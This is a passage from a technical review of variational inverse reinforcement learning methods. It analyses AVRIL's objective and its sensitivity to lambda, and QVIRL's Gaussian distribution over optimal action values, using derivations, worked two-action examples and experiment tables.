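$$\mathcal{F}(\phi,\theta) = \sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log\frac{\exp(\beta Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta Q_\theta(s,b))} - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\phi(r(s,a))\,\|\,p(r(s,a))\bigr) + \lambda\log q_\phi(\delta_\theta)\Bigr].$$

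The first term rewards the Q-network for predicting the demonstrator's choices. The second keeps the encoder close to the prior, and the third ties the two networks together with strength $\lambda$. Training repeats three steps until the objective stops improving:

1. Draw a random batch of transitions.
2. Compute the three terms on the batch and scale them up to the size of the whole dataset.
3. Adjust both networks by one gradient step on the total.

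In a textbook constrained optimisation, the algorithm would adjust $\lambda$ until the constraint held. In AVRIL the user chooses $\lambda$ and leaves it fixed.

### The missing term of the ELBO

AVRIL keeps the ELBO's divergence from the prior but replaces the expected log-likelihood with the log-likelihood under $Q_\theta$, which does not contain the reward. Chan and van der Schaar call this step "theoretically suspect", because each reward function has its own action values and a single Q-function cannot represent a distribution of rewards. They aim for a Q-network that reflects the expected reward. Two papers that adapt AVRIL to language models raise related concerns. *X-KD* (2026) calls the likelihood inconsistent with the ELBO and the third term an indirect repair, while *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes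 that the Q-network has to learn from a reward that is still changing.

The result is no longer a lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, as the two-action example shows. For eight choices of action 1 and two of action 2, numerical integration gives $\log p(\mathcal{D}) \approx -6.14$. With $\lambda = 0$ in AVRIL, the encoder can stay at the prior, which makes the divergence zero, while the Q-network fits the observed 80% exactly. The objective is then $8\ln0.8 + 2\ln0.2 \approx -5.00$, which is above $\log p(\mathcal{D})$. In the true ELBO, a better fit requires moving $q$ away from the prior, which increases the divergence term, whereas AVRIL at $\lambda = 0$ can improve the fit by changing only the Q-network.

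A positive $\lambda$ penalizes it again, but does so by adding a log density, which has no upper limit because a narrow Gaussian can have an arbitrarily high peak. A user therefore can't treat a higher objective value as evidence that $q$ is closer to the posterior, or use it to compare two settings of $\lambda$.

### Behavioural cloning with a penalty on the reward

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as classification, predicting the action from the state. The first term of AVRIL's objective, taken alone, does the same, with $\beta Q_\theta$ as the classifier's raw outputs. This term does not require those outputs to be consistent from one state to the next.

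The overall level of these outputs in each state is also arbitrary, for the reason given in the section on identifiability, but AVRIL's other two terms constrain it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 10 to every action value would raise every implied reward by $10 - 0.9\times10 = 1$. The encoder would have to raise its reward estimates to match, and the prior penalises estimates for moving away from zero.

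Chan and van der Schaar state this as a proposition. If the encoder's mean equals the average implied reward and the prior is a standard normal, the divergence term becomes

$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\bigr)^2 + g(\sigma^2)\Bigr], \qquad g(\sigma^2) = \tfrac12\bigl(\sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\bigr).$$

The proof only substitutes the implied reward for $\mu$ in the formula for the divergence between two Gaussians. AVRIL is then behavioural cloning with a penalty on the squared implied reward, similar to earlier imitation methods that push implied rewards towards zero. A squared penalty shrinks large rewards the most and rarely makes any reward exactly zero, so the paper's term "sparsity penalty" is loose. The Laplacian prior from the first section would come closer to producing a sparse reward.

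The penalty's effect also depends on whether the reward can vary with the action. If the reward depends only on the state, the encoder assigns the same reward distribution to every action in that state, so the Q-network must represent a preference between two actions through differences in where they lead. If the reward can also depend on the action, the encoder can represent part of that preference in the reward. Chan and van der Schaar expect this to make the policy worse, though the reward may be easier to interpret.

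### The original experiments

The main test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with patients' conditions and treatments at one-day intervals. The first task was to predict whether clinicians put the patient on a ventilator. The second was to predict both that decision and whether they gave antibiotics, which makes four possible actions. The researchers trained AVRIL and five other offline imitation methods on part of the data and measured how well they predicted decisions in the rest. The table compares AVRIL with behavioural cloning and with energy-based distribution matching (EDM), which the researchers considered the best offline imitation method at the time. The row "A-RL" gives results for a second policy, trained on AVRIL's learned reward.

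| Method | Ventilator: accuracy | Ventilator: average precision | Ventilator and antibiotics: accuracy | Ventilator and antibiotics: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 | 0.904 | 0.700 | 0.665 |
| EDM | 0.882 | 0.909 | 0.716 | 0.682 |
| A-RL | 0.875 | 0.927 | 0.718 | 0.665 |
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.940 | 0.754 | 0.708 |

AVRIL was more accurate than behavioural cloning by about 2 percentage points with two actions and 5 with four. It also had the highest average precision in both tasks. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was slightly higher for EDM with two actions (0.920 against 0.917) and for AVRIL with four (0.884 against 0.873).

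These scores are good evidence that AVRIL imitates well, but they provide little evidence about the reward. The Q-network makes the predictions without using the encoder's variance, so halving or doubling that variance after training would not change any score. The scores can't confirm the mean reward either, because every potential-shaped version of a reward predicts the same choices.

A-RL tests AVRIL's reward more directly by training a new Q-network on it offline, as if it were the true reward. The new policy was about as accurate as behavioural cloning in the first task and somewhat more accurate in the second, so the learned reward contains information about how the clinicians behave. The test is still weak, because the log-policy reward from the section on identifiability would pass it without revealing which outcomes the clinicians value.

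Chan and van der Schaar also inspected the inferred rewards. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for using a ventilator rose as blood oxygen fell below average. When the reward was a linear function of the patient's state alone, blood pressure had the largest weight. Both results are medically plausible, but plausibility is the only available check because no one knows the clinicians' true reward function.

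The second set of experiments used three simulated control tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole), Acrobot (swinging a jointed arm above a given height) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). The demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each method received 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories from a pool of 1,000, keeping only every 20th step in CartPole and Acrobot and every fifth in LunarLander. The researchers then ran the learned policy for 300 episodes and repeated the procedure ten times. AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level in all three tasks, though it sometimes needed more trajectories than the specialised imitation methods. The researchers used the tasks' known reward functions only to score the policies, not to check the inferred rewards.

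Only the last experiment compared the reward distribution with a known reward. In a ten-by-ten grid, the bottom right corner had a reward of 1 and the other 99 squares had 0. AVRIL's mean reward was highest in that corner, but it was also clearly positive in two other squares, at 0.8 and 0.5 on a scale where the corner has 1.0. The standard deviations were generally higher in squares the demonstrator rarely or never entered. Chan and van der Schaar present this as the uncertainty a Bayesian method should have where it has no evidence.

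The match is only rough. The corner was the most visited square, yet its standard deviation was 0.5 on the map's scale, while many less visited squares were at 0.0. The wide uncertainty elsewhere is also a weak test, because this version of AVRIL stores a separate mean and variance for each square, and an unvisited square contributes no choices and no implied rewards. Its variance either stays at its starting value or moves to the prior's, depending on whether the divergence term covers it. An exact posterior can also give information about unvisited squares, as it did for the −30 square in the three-by-three grid.

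The paper did not compare AVRIL's distribution with a posterior from MCMC. It left out earlier Bayesian methods because they would have needed thousands of training runs, each taking minutes. That is a fair reason for the medical data but not for a grid of 100 squares. Even so, *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) describes AVRIL as estimating the posterior accurately.

### What λ does to the variance

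AVRIL's objective is simple enough that we can work out by hand how wide its reward distribution should be. The derivation below is new and does not come from the papers discussed here.

Take a standard normal prior and write $v$ for the encoder's variance $\sigma^2$. For one transition, the terms of the objective that contain $v$ are

$$-\tfrac12\bigl(v - \ln v\bigr) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Bigl(\ln v + \frac{(\delta_\theta-\mu)^2}{v}\Bigr).$$

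Now assume, as the proposition above does, that the encoder's mean equals the implied reward. The last fraction vanishes, which leaves $\tfrac12(1-\lambda)\ln v - \tfrac12 v$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2v} - \frac12 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = 1-\lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best variance is 0.8. If the same transition occurs $n$ times, all of these terms are multiplied by $n$, so the solution stays the same. The variance therefore depends on the user's choice of $\lambda$ and not on the amount of data.

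If $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the coefficient of $\ln v$ is negative, and the objective grows without limit as $v$ shrinks to zero. This happens even if the policy ignores the demonstrations. If both networks output zero everywhere, the policy is random and every implied reward equals its mean, so a small enough variance would still give a higher objective than any other solution. An optimiser that runs long enough would collapse the distribution to a point.

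The assumption that $\mu = \delta_\theta$ is an idealisation, because the prior also pulls the mean towards zero. If the encoder's mean is unconstrained, the best mean is $\mu = \lambda\delta_\theta/(v+\lambda)$, and the best variance is $1-\lambda$ where the implied reward is zero and larger elsewhere. This may partly explain why the rewarded corner of the ten-by-ten grid kept a sizeable standard deviation even though it was visited often.

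The independence from the amount of data holds even without the idealisation. The objective is a sum over transitions, so copying every demonstration a hundred times multiplies the whole objective by a hundred and does not move its maximum. An exact posterior would become much narrower. AVRIL counts the divergence from the prior once per transition, rather than once in total as in the ELBO, so adding demonstrations does not reduce the prior's influence.

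The two-action example shows the size of the effect. Each episode ends after one choice, so the implied reward equals the action's value. The table gives the maximum of AVRIL's objective, with the mean left free, when the demonstrator takes action 1 in 80% of the choices.

| Method | Mean of $r_1 - r_2$ | Variance of $r_1 - r_2$ | Predicted rate of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVRIL, $\lambda = 0.1$, any number of choices | 0.12 | 1.89 | 78% |
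| AVRIL, $\lambda = 0.2$, any number of choices | 0.21 | 1.74 | 77% |
| AVRIL, $\lambda = 0.5$, any number of choices | 0.44 | 1.17 | 73% |
| AVRIL, $\lambda = 0.9$, any number of choices | 0.69 | 0.25 | 69% |
| Exact posterior, 10 choices | 1.16 | 0.45 | 74% |
| Exact posterior, 1,000 choices | 1.38 | 0.006 | 80% |

At $\lambda = 0.2$, the encoder assigns only a 56% probability to action 1 being better, compared with 97% under the exact posterior after ten choices. The Q-network still predicts the demonstrator's behaviour well. The two networks can differ this much because a wide Gaussian assigns reasonable density to rewards implied by the Q-network, even when they are far from the Gaussian's mean.

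The last column also shows that held-out predictions are a poor guide for choosing $\lambda$. AVRIL's predictions are closest to the true rate of 80% when $\lambda$ is smallest, and they match it exactly at $\lambda = 0$. But at $\lambda = 0$ nothing connects the encoder to the demonstrations, so the approximate posterior is the same as the prior.

### A comparison with sampled posteriors

Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with samples from ValueWalk in an appendix to their 2026 paper on QVIRL. They used a three-by-three grid like the one in the first section, but with a reward of 100 in the goal corner, −30 on the obstacle and a 10% chance that a move goes in a random direction. The methods saw five trajectories. The prior for each square's reward had mean 0 and a standard deviation of 66. (The appendix writes $\mathcal{N}(0,66)$, but the posterior widths it reports are possible only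 if 66 is the standard deviation.)

They tried three values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | AVRIL's reward distribution |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Essentially the prior |
| 0.2 | Standard deviation below 0.2 in five of nine squares, where ValueWalk's samples give 40 to 64 |
| 0.5 | Standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of nine squares |

At $\lambda = 0.2$, AVRIL's mean rewards and action values also stayed near zero in almost every square, although its predictions still agreed with the demonstrations. A penalty on large rewards would produce this pattern. If $\beta = 1$, an action whose value is 10 higher than each of the four alternatives has a probability above 99.9%. Action values on the scale of a reward of 100 would hardly predict the choices any better, so the prior favours small ones. The exact posterior is wide because all of these scales fit the data.

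Bajgar and colleagues attribute the narrow distributions to the single Q-function. Only one reward function is exactly consistent with a given set of action values, so the reward distribution can be only as wide as the looseness of the constraint allows. This agrees with the derivation above, in which the distribution shrinks from the prior to a point as the constraint tightens, and no intermediate strength makes its width reflect the evidence.

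However, they tested a modified version of AVRIL. The original learns only from transitions in the demonstrations, so it would never update the rewards of squares the demonstrator did not visit. To make the comparison fairer in a world with known dynamics, they wrote a "dynamics-aware" version. It computes the implied reward from the transition probabilities and the best next action, and it applies both the constraint and the divergence from the prior to all states and actions. Only the first term uses the demonstrated choices, so the balance between the three terms differs from the original. The researchers were also testing a rival to their own method, and the appendix may not have been peer reviewed.

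The change in weights matters because the original weighting does not predict a collapse at these values of $\lambda$. With a prior standard deviation of 66, the best variance is $(1-\lambda)\times66^2$, which gives standard deviations of about 63, 59 and 47 for the three settings. The collapse may occur because the rewards in this grid depend only on the square, while each square has five actions. If the divergence counts once per square and the constraint once per action, the constraint has five times its nominal weight. The best variance is then $(1-5\lambda)\times66^2$, which reaches zero at $\lambda = 0.2$, the setting at which five squares collapsed. This explanation fits less well at $\lambda = 0.1$, where it predicts a standard deviation of 47 instead of the prior's 66. The appendix does not specify the weighting precisely enough to confirm it or rule it out. The appendix also prints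 the constraint as a sum of densities instead of log densities. That is probably a misprint, but if the program also summed densities, the objective would be unbounded for any positive $\lambda$.

So the exact thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are specific to this modified version and this grid, but the dependence on $\lambda$ also applies to the original AVRIL, since it follows from the original objective. The original paper gives no rule for choosing $\lambda$. In a larger test on 100 random grids, which a later section covers, Bajgar and colleagues chose the value that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk's samples, but its distributions were still too narrow. Tuning $\lambda$ this way requires samples from the true posterior, which are not available for the large problems AVRIL is meant for.

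## QVIRL: a distribution over optimal action values

Bajgar and colleagues wrote the paper on QVIRL (Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning) for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. The method replaces AVRIL's single Q-function with a Gaussian distribution over the optimal action values $Q^*$, and derives the reward distribution from it. Like ValueWalk, QVIRL avoids planning by computing rewards from values. Outside the Atari experiments, each training run took between 2 and 15 minutes on one CPU core.

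QVIRL approximates three parts of the calculation that are difficult even with Gaussian distributions: the maximum in the Bellman equation, the average choice probability, and the divergence from the prior in a continuous world.

### From state-action pairs to rewards

An encoder network takes a state-action pair and outputs a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and an embedding $e$, which is a short list of numbers (four in the experiments). A kernel $k$ turns the distance between two embeddings into a correlation, so the covariance of two action values is

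$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(Q^*(s,a),\,Q^*(s',a')\bigr) = \sigma(s,a)\,\sigma(s',a')\,k\bigl(e(s,a),\,e(s',a')\bigr).$$

Bajgar and colleagues use a radial-basis-function kernel, which falls smoothly as the distance between embeddings grows. With a length scale of 1, embeddings 0.46 apart have a correlation of 0.9, and embeddings 2 apart have a correlation of 0.14. The network can therefore produce a joint Gaussian for any batch of state-action pairs without storing a full covariance matrix. In a small finite world, the method can store the means and that matrix instead.

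This kernel is never negative, so the network version cannot represent a negative correlation between two action values. Suppose a demonstrator walks up to a table with two objects on it. If one object is worthless, the demonstrator probably came for the other, so the values of picking them up should be negatively correlated.

The reward follows from the Bellman equation, rearranged:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

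Because the right-hand side is now uncertain, the reward is too. QVIRL connects the two without the second network or soft constraint that AVRIL requires.

### Why the values need correlations

Demonstrations provide information about the differences between action values in a state, but not about their overall level. In the two-state world above, with a standard Gaussian prior on each reward and unlimited demonstrations, the value of each action in B has a standard deviation of about 5, while the difference between them is exactly 0.9. If the two values were modelled as independent Gaussians with that standard deviation, their difference would have a standard deviation of 7.1, and the predicted probability of choosing the better action would be about 55% instead of 71%. To predict the choices correctly, an approximation that treats the values as independent would have to be far too certain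 about their level.

The Bellman equation also links values in successive states. The reward for staying in B is $Q^*(B,\text{stay}) - 0.9\,V(B)$. When staying is certainly the best action, $V(B)$ equals $Q^*(B,\text{stay})$, so the reward is a tenth of that value and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the two terms as independent would give a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{1+0.81} \approx 6.7$, more than 13 times the correct value.

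### The maximum over the next actions

The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, but its mean and variance have exact formulas when there are only two. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published them for any pair of jointly normal variables. Let the means be $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and the covariance $c$. Write $\omega^2 = \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c$ for the variance of the difference and $\nu = (\mu_1-\mu_2)/\omega$. Then the maximum $M$ satisfies

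$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \mu_1\Phi(\nu) + \mu_2\Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[M^2] = (\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)\,\Phi(\nu) + (\mu_2^2+\sigma_2^2)\,\Phi(-\nu) + (\mu_1+\mu_2)\,\omega\,\varphi(\nu),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose the next state offers two actions whose values are independent, one $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$ and the other $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Then $\omega = 1.41$, $\nu = 0.71$, $\Phi(\nu) = 0.76$ and $\varphi(\nu) = 0.31$. The mean of the maximum is $0.76 + 1.41\times0.31 = 1.20$ and its variance is 0.76. The mean is above 1 because the second action sometimes has the higher value.

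For more than two actions, QVIRL takes the maximum of the first two actions' values, replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then does the same with that Gaussian and the third action's value, and so on through the remaining actions. Hennig's *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) points out that matching the mean and variance minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ among Gaussians, the opposite direction to the one in the ELBO.

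The result can depend on the order of the actions. If we add a third independent action with value $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ to the example, the mean of the maximum is 1.332 when the third action comes last and 1.328 when the $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$ action comes last. The exact value is 1.329. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026), which applies the same recursion to uncertain terrain heights, found that changing the order moved the mean by less than 0.1% and the standard deviation by less than 0.35% at the median.

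Bajgar and colleagues also tested a simpler "max-mean" rule, which treats the action with the highest mean as certainly the best and uses that action's value distribution. In the two-action example, this gives a mean and variance of 1. The mean is 0.20 too low, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the inferred reward is 0.18 too high. Max-mean and Clark's formulas nearly agree when one action is clearly the best or when the action values are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, Clark's formulas also give a mean and variance of 1.00.

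The variance of the reward depends on how the current action value varies with the next state's value. With one possible next state,

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q^*,V^*) + \gamma^2\sigma_V^2.$$

The covariance of $Q^*(s,a)$ with the maximum is an average of its covariances with the individual action values, each weighted by the probability that the action is the better one. In the example, the weights are $\Phi(\nu) = 0.76$ and $0.24$. Suppose that $Q^*(s,a)$ has mean 2 and variance 1, and that its covariances with the two action values at the next state are 0.8 and 0.3. Its covariance with the maximum is then $0.76\times0.8 + 0.24\times0.3 = 0.68$. The reward has mean $2 - 0.9\times1.20 = 0.92$ and variance $1 - 1.8\times0.68 + 0.81\times0.76 = 0.39$. Without the covariance term, the variance would be 1.62.

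Bajgar and colleagues checked the max-mean rule on a three-by-three grid by applying it to the value distribution in ValueWalk's samples. The resulting reward distributions matched the sampled ones in all but two squares, where it was unclear which next action was best. They found that the rule works well in most cases and recommend that anyone re-implementing QVIRL start with it and later refine the implementation with Clark's method, which they used for their main results.

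They also examined whether Gaussians suit these posteriors. On another three-by-three grid with a Gaussian prior, QVIRL's distributions of the state values were close to ValueWalk's samples. The reward distributions fitted less well because many of the sampled distributions had a longer tail on the left, although the means and variances roughly matched. We should partly expect this skew, because the reward subtracts a maximum of Gaussians, which usually has its longer tail on the right. The paper suggests a transformation of the Gaussian that could model such skew, but leaves it to future work.

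### The average choice probability

QVIRL's likelihood is the probability of the demonstrator's action, averaged over the distribution of action values. This average of a softmax (the Boltzmann formula) over a Gaussian has no known closed form. QVIRL uses a formula from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, who developed it for image classifiers and similar networks:

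$$p(a\mid s) \approx \Biggl[\sum_{a'}\exp\Biggl(-\frac{\beta\,(\mu_a-\mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{3}{\pi^2}\beta^2\,\omega_{aa'}^2}}\Biggr)\Biggr]^{-1}.$$

Here $\omega_{aa'}^2$ is the variance of the difference between the values of $a$ and $a'$. The more uncertain this difference is, the more the square root shrinks it, which moves the choice probabilities closer to equal.

For the same two actions with $\beta = 1$, the difference has mean 1 and variance 2. The formula gives $\sigma(1/\sqrt{1.61}) \approx 0.69$ for the first action, compared with $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ if we ignore the uncertainty. Numerical integration gives 0.675, so the formula corrects about three quarters of the error from ignoring the uncertainty. Lu and colleagues also allow $\pi/8$ in place of $3/\pi^2$, which would give 0.679 here. They leave a precise analysis of the errors to future work.

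For more than two actions, the formula needs a further approximation, which *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes separately. It rewrites the softmax in terms of pairwise comparisons and averages each one separately, ignoring how they vary together. This can cause a much larger error. Suppose a robot can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or take any of four doors into the same unexplored area, whose value has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Every pairwise comparison is even on average, so the formula gives each of the five actions a probability of 20%. The exact average probability of staying is 30%, because a demonstrator who knows the area is bad almost always stays.

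Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with 10,000 random samples for two actions, varying the mean and spread of one value and the correlation between the two. They judged it reasonably good, though worse at low correlations, where the difference between the values is more uncertain. Two actions give only one comparison, so this check cannot reveal errors from averaging several comparisons separately, as the formula does in their five-action gridworlds.

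A smaller issue is that the approximate probabilities may not add up to 1 when there are three or more actions. For independent values with means 2, 1 and 0 and variances 9, 1 and 1, they add up to 0.998. Lu and colleagues rescale them, but the formula printed in the QVIRL paper does not.

Random sampling with the reparameterisation trick is an alternative to the formula. Bajgar and colleagues report that sampling destabilised training and produced worse policies, though they did not tune it extensively because it was so slow.

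### The divergence from the prior

In a finite world with a Gaussian prior, both the prior and QVIRL's reward distribution are multivariate Gaussians, and their divergence has an exact formula. QVIRL then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log p(a\mid s;\theta) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(r)\,\|\,p(r)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the distribution over action values. The divergence covers every state and action and counts once, however many demonstrations there are.

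A continuous world has infinitely many states, so the program can only compute the divergence on a batch of transitions $B$. With a Gaussian process as the prior, the loss for one batch becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{|B|}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(r_B)\,\|\,p(r_B)\bigr) - \sum_{(s,a)\in B_{\text{expert}}}\log p(a\mid s;\theta),$$

where $r_B$ are the rewards in the batch and $B_{\text{expert}}$ are the demonstrator's transitions in it. Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that this "unfortunately introduces the hyperparameter $\lambda$", because Bayes' theorem no longer determines the balance between the two terms.

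The QVIRL paper's appendix criticises AVRIL's sensitivity to its hyperparameter $\lambda$ and says that "QVIRL has no such hyperparameter". This is true in a narrow sense. AVRIL's $\lambda$ controls how closely the reward distribution must agree with the Q-function, and QVIRL enforces that agreement by construction. But in the continuous version of QVIRL, the user must still choose a weight that affects the width of the reward distribution. The paper also says that QVIRL is robust to the balance between the likelihood and the divergence, but it reports no experiment that varies this balance.

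With a fixed $\lambda$, as in AVRIL, the width does not depend on the number of repeated observations, because copying every demonstration leaves the average batch unchanged. To restore the correct dependence, $\lambda$ would have to shrink as the dataset grows. But no single correction is exact, because the divergence on a batch depends on how similar its states are. For 64 nearly identical states, the joint divergence is about as large as for one, so dividing by 64 almost removes it.

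Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from outside the demonstrations to the batch, for example from trial runs of the learned policy, an existing dataset, or random states and actions. Without these auxiliary transitions, the loss does not constrain the network where the demonstrator never went, so the network's uncertainty there is an extrapolation. The auxiliary transitions enter only the divergence term, and they can come from an agent of any skill because the rearranged Bellman equation holds for every action. Some of the paper's experiments use only the demonstrations, mostly to allow a fair comparison with earlier methods.

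If the transition probabilities are unknown, QVIRL uses the one next state recorded in each transition. This is exact if the environment is deterministic, but only a crude approximation if it is random. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The correct amount to subtract from the action value is $0.9\times9 = 8.1$, but a single transition gives either 9 or 0. These average to 8.1 over many transitions, so Bajgar and colleagues expect more data to help. But the divergence penalises the square of each reward estimate, and the average square is larger when the estimates vary between transitions. More data does not remove this extra penalty, which favours values that differ too little between the possible next states.

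### Rewards that depend only on the state

An eight-by-eight grid with five actions has 320 action values. If the reward depends only on the square, there are just 64 unknown rewards, and most combinations of action values are impossible. A Gaussian over all 320 values would need zero width in 256 directions, which causes numerical problems. QVIRL's state-only variant instead uses one optimal value $V^*(s)$ per state and computes

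$$R(s) = V^*(s) - \gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s'), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

In the two-state world, the values are 9 in A and 10 in B. The rewards are therefore $9 - 0.9\times10 = 0$ in A and $10 - 0.9\times10 = 1$ in B, and staying in A has value $0 + 0.9\times9 = 8.1$. The first equation, which gives the rewards, still contains a maximum, so this variant also needs Clark's method or the max-mean rule. The second equation gives the action values for the likelihood.

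### Log of the average, average of the logs

QVIRL's loss resembles the negative ELBO but has a different likelihood term. The ELBO contains $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(a\mid s,Q^*)]$, the average of the log probability, while QVIRL uses $\log\mathbb{E}_q[p(a\mid s,Q^*)]$, the log of the average probability. By Jensen's inequality, QVIRL's term is at least as large, so its loss is at most the negative ELBO. Procházka (2026), in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors*, writes the negative ELBO as the sum of the log loss of the averaged predictions, the divergence from the prior, and one Jensen gap per observation. QVIRL's loss consists of the first two terms.

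QVIRL's objective is not a lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal{D})$. In the two-action example with eight choices out of ten, $\log p(\mathcal{D}) \approx -6.14$, but the objective reaches $-5.51$. Bajgar and colleagues describe the loss as "ELBO-like" and do not discuss the difference.

Leaving out the gaps changes what the width of the distribution means. Under the ELBO, a reward function must predict all the choices well to receive much probability, whereas QVIRL's objective only requires the prediction averaged over the distribution to be right. If a demonstrator takes action 1 in 80% of choices, this can be explained by a single moderate preference or by a wide distribution in which most rewards strongly favour action 1 and some favour action 2.

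The two-action example shows how wide the distribution stays. None of the papers discussed here contains the following derivation. Let $d$ be the difference between the two action values, with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,2)$ and $\beta = 1$, and let QVIRL's distribution be $\mathcal{N}(m,v)$. Write $\kappa = 3/\pi^2$. The predicted rate of action 1 is then $\sigma(c)$, where

$$c = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\kappa v}}.$$

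As the number of choices grows, the likelihood term outweighs the prior and pushes the predicted rate to exactly 80%, so $c = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$. This determines only one combination of $m$ and $v$. Any variance is possible if the mean is adjusted to match, and the divergence from the prior selects among the solutions. Substituting $m^2 = c^2(1+\kappa v)$, the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\frac v2 + \frac{c^2(1+\kappa v)}{2} - 1 - \ln\frac v2\Bigr].$$

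Setting its derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$\frac12 + \frac{\kappa c^2}{2} - \frac1v = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{2}{1+\kappa c^2} \approx 1.26.$$

The variance therefore never falls below 1.26, while the exact posterior's variance goes to zero. Using the exact average probability instead of the softmax formula still leaves a variance of about 1.13, so the formula is not the cause. The table gives the best solution for QVIRL's finite-world loss when the demonstrator takes action 1 in 80% of the choices.

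| Choices | QVIRL: mean (variance) of $d$ | QVIRL: predicted rate of action 1 | Exact posterior: mean (variance) of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 (1.55) | 73% | 1.16 (0.45) |
| 100 | 1.57 (1.30) | 79% | 1.36 (0.06) |
| 1,000 | 1.62 (1.27) | 80% | 1.38 (0.006) |
| Unlimited | 1.63 (1.26) | 80% | 1.39 (0) |

Even with unlimited choices, QVIRL gives a probability of only 93% that action 1 is better, which is lower than the exact posterior's probability after ten choices. The true ELBO would rule out the solution in the last row, because that solution's Jensen gap of about 0.09 per choice adds up to a penalty of more than 90 after 1,000 choices.

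Statisticians have deliberately used objectives of this kind to improve predictions. *Direct loss minimization algorithms for sparse Gaussian processes* (2020) argues that training should minimise the loss of the averaged prediction if users will rely on that prediction. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, recommend such an objective for models that are partly wrong. An ordinary posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameter even if no parameter fits well, while theirs remains spread out. For QVIRL, this could be an advantage if the demonstrator's preferences vary from one occasion to the next, but the spread would then describe that variation and not an observer's uncertainty.

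When the model is correct, the distribution these methods learn should narrow to a point, as an ordinary posterior does. Lai, Linero and Yao (2024) prove this in *Predictive variational inference* for cases where only one distribution gives the best predictions. Repeated choices between two actions don't meet this condition, because a point mass at 1.39 and the wide Gaussian in the last row both predict 80%. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the best distribution may not be unique and suggest breaking ties with a penalty, such as the divergence from the prior. In QVIRL, that penalty favours the wide Gaussian, because a point mass has infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior.

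The published tests are poorly suited to detecting this problem. The main comparison with ValueWalk, covered in a later section, uses five demonstrations of five steps each on grids of 64 squares. With at most 25 choices in total, the demonstrator rarely makes more than a few in the same square. After one choice in the two-action example, QVIRL's variance for $d$ is 1.87 and the exact variance is 1.47, a much smaller discrepancy than after 100 choices.

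That comparison also measures how well QVIRL captures individual rewards, but the undetermined part of the reward hides most of the error. With unlimited choices in the two-action example, QVIRL gives each reward a variance of 0.82, while the exact posterior gives 0.50. The paper reports predictions of held-out actions for larger numbers of demonstrations, but these cannot reveal the problem either, because the wide solution predicts the correct rate.

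The tests support QVIRL's accuracy when demonstrations are few, but they do not show that its uncertainty shrinks correctly as demonstrations accumulate. A direct test would run QVIRL and ValueWalk on hundreds of demonstrated choices in the same few states and compare their uncertainty about the differences between action values. If QVIRL's uncertainty remained large, an active learner using it might keep requesting demonstrations of preferences that earlier demonstrations had already made clear.

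## Variational methods that infer something other than a reward posterior

The reward posterior describes an observer's uncertainty about a fixed reward function. Other IRL methods also optimise a variational bound or output a distribution, but they do not approximate this posterior. Most of them model a distribution over something else, such as trajectories, and return a single reward function. One recent method does output a distribution over rewards, but it describes how the reward varies from one occasion to the next.

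### Distributions over trajectories

Control as inference recasts planning as probabilistic inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each time step a binary variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ that equals 1 if the step is "optimal", with probability

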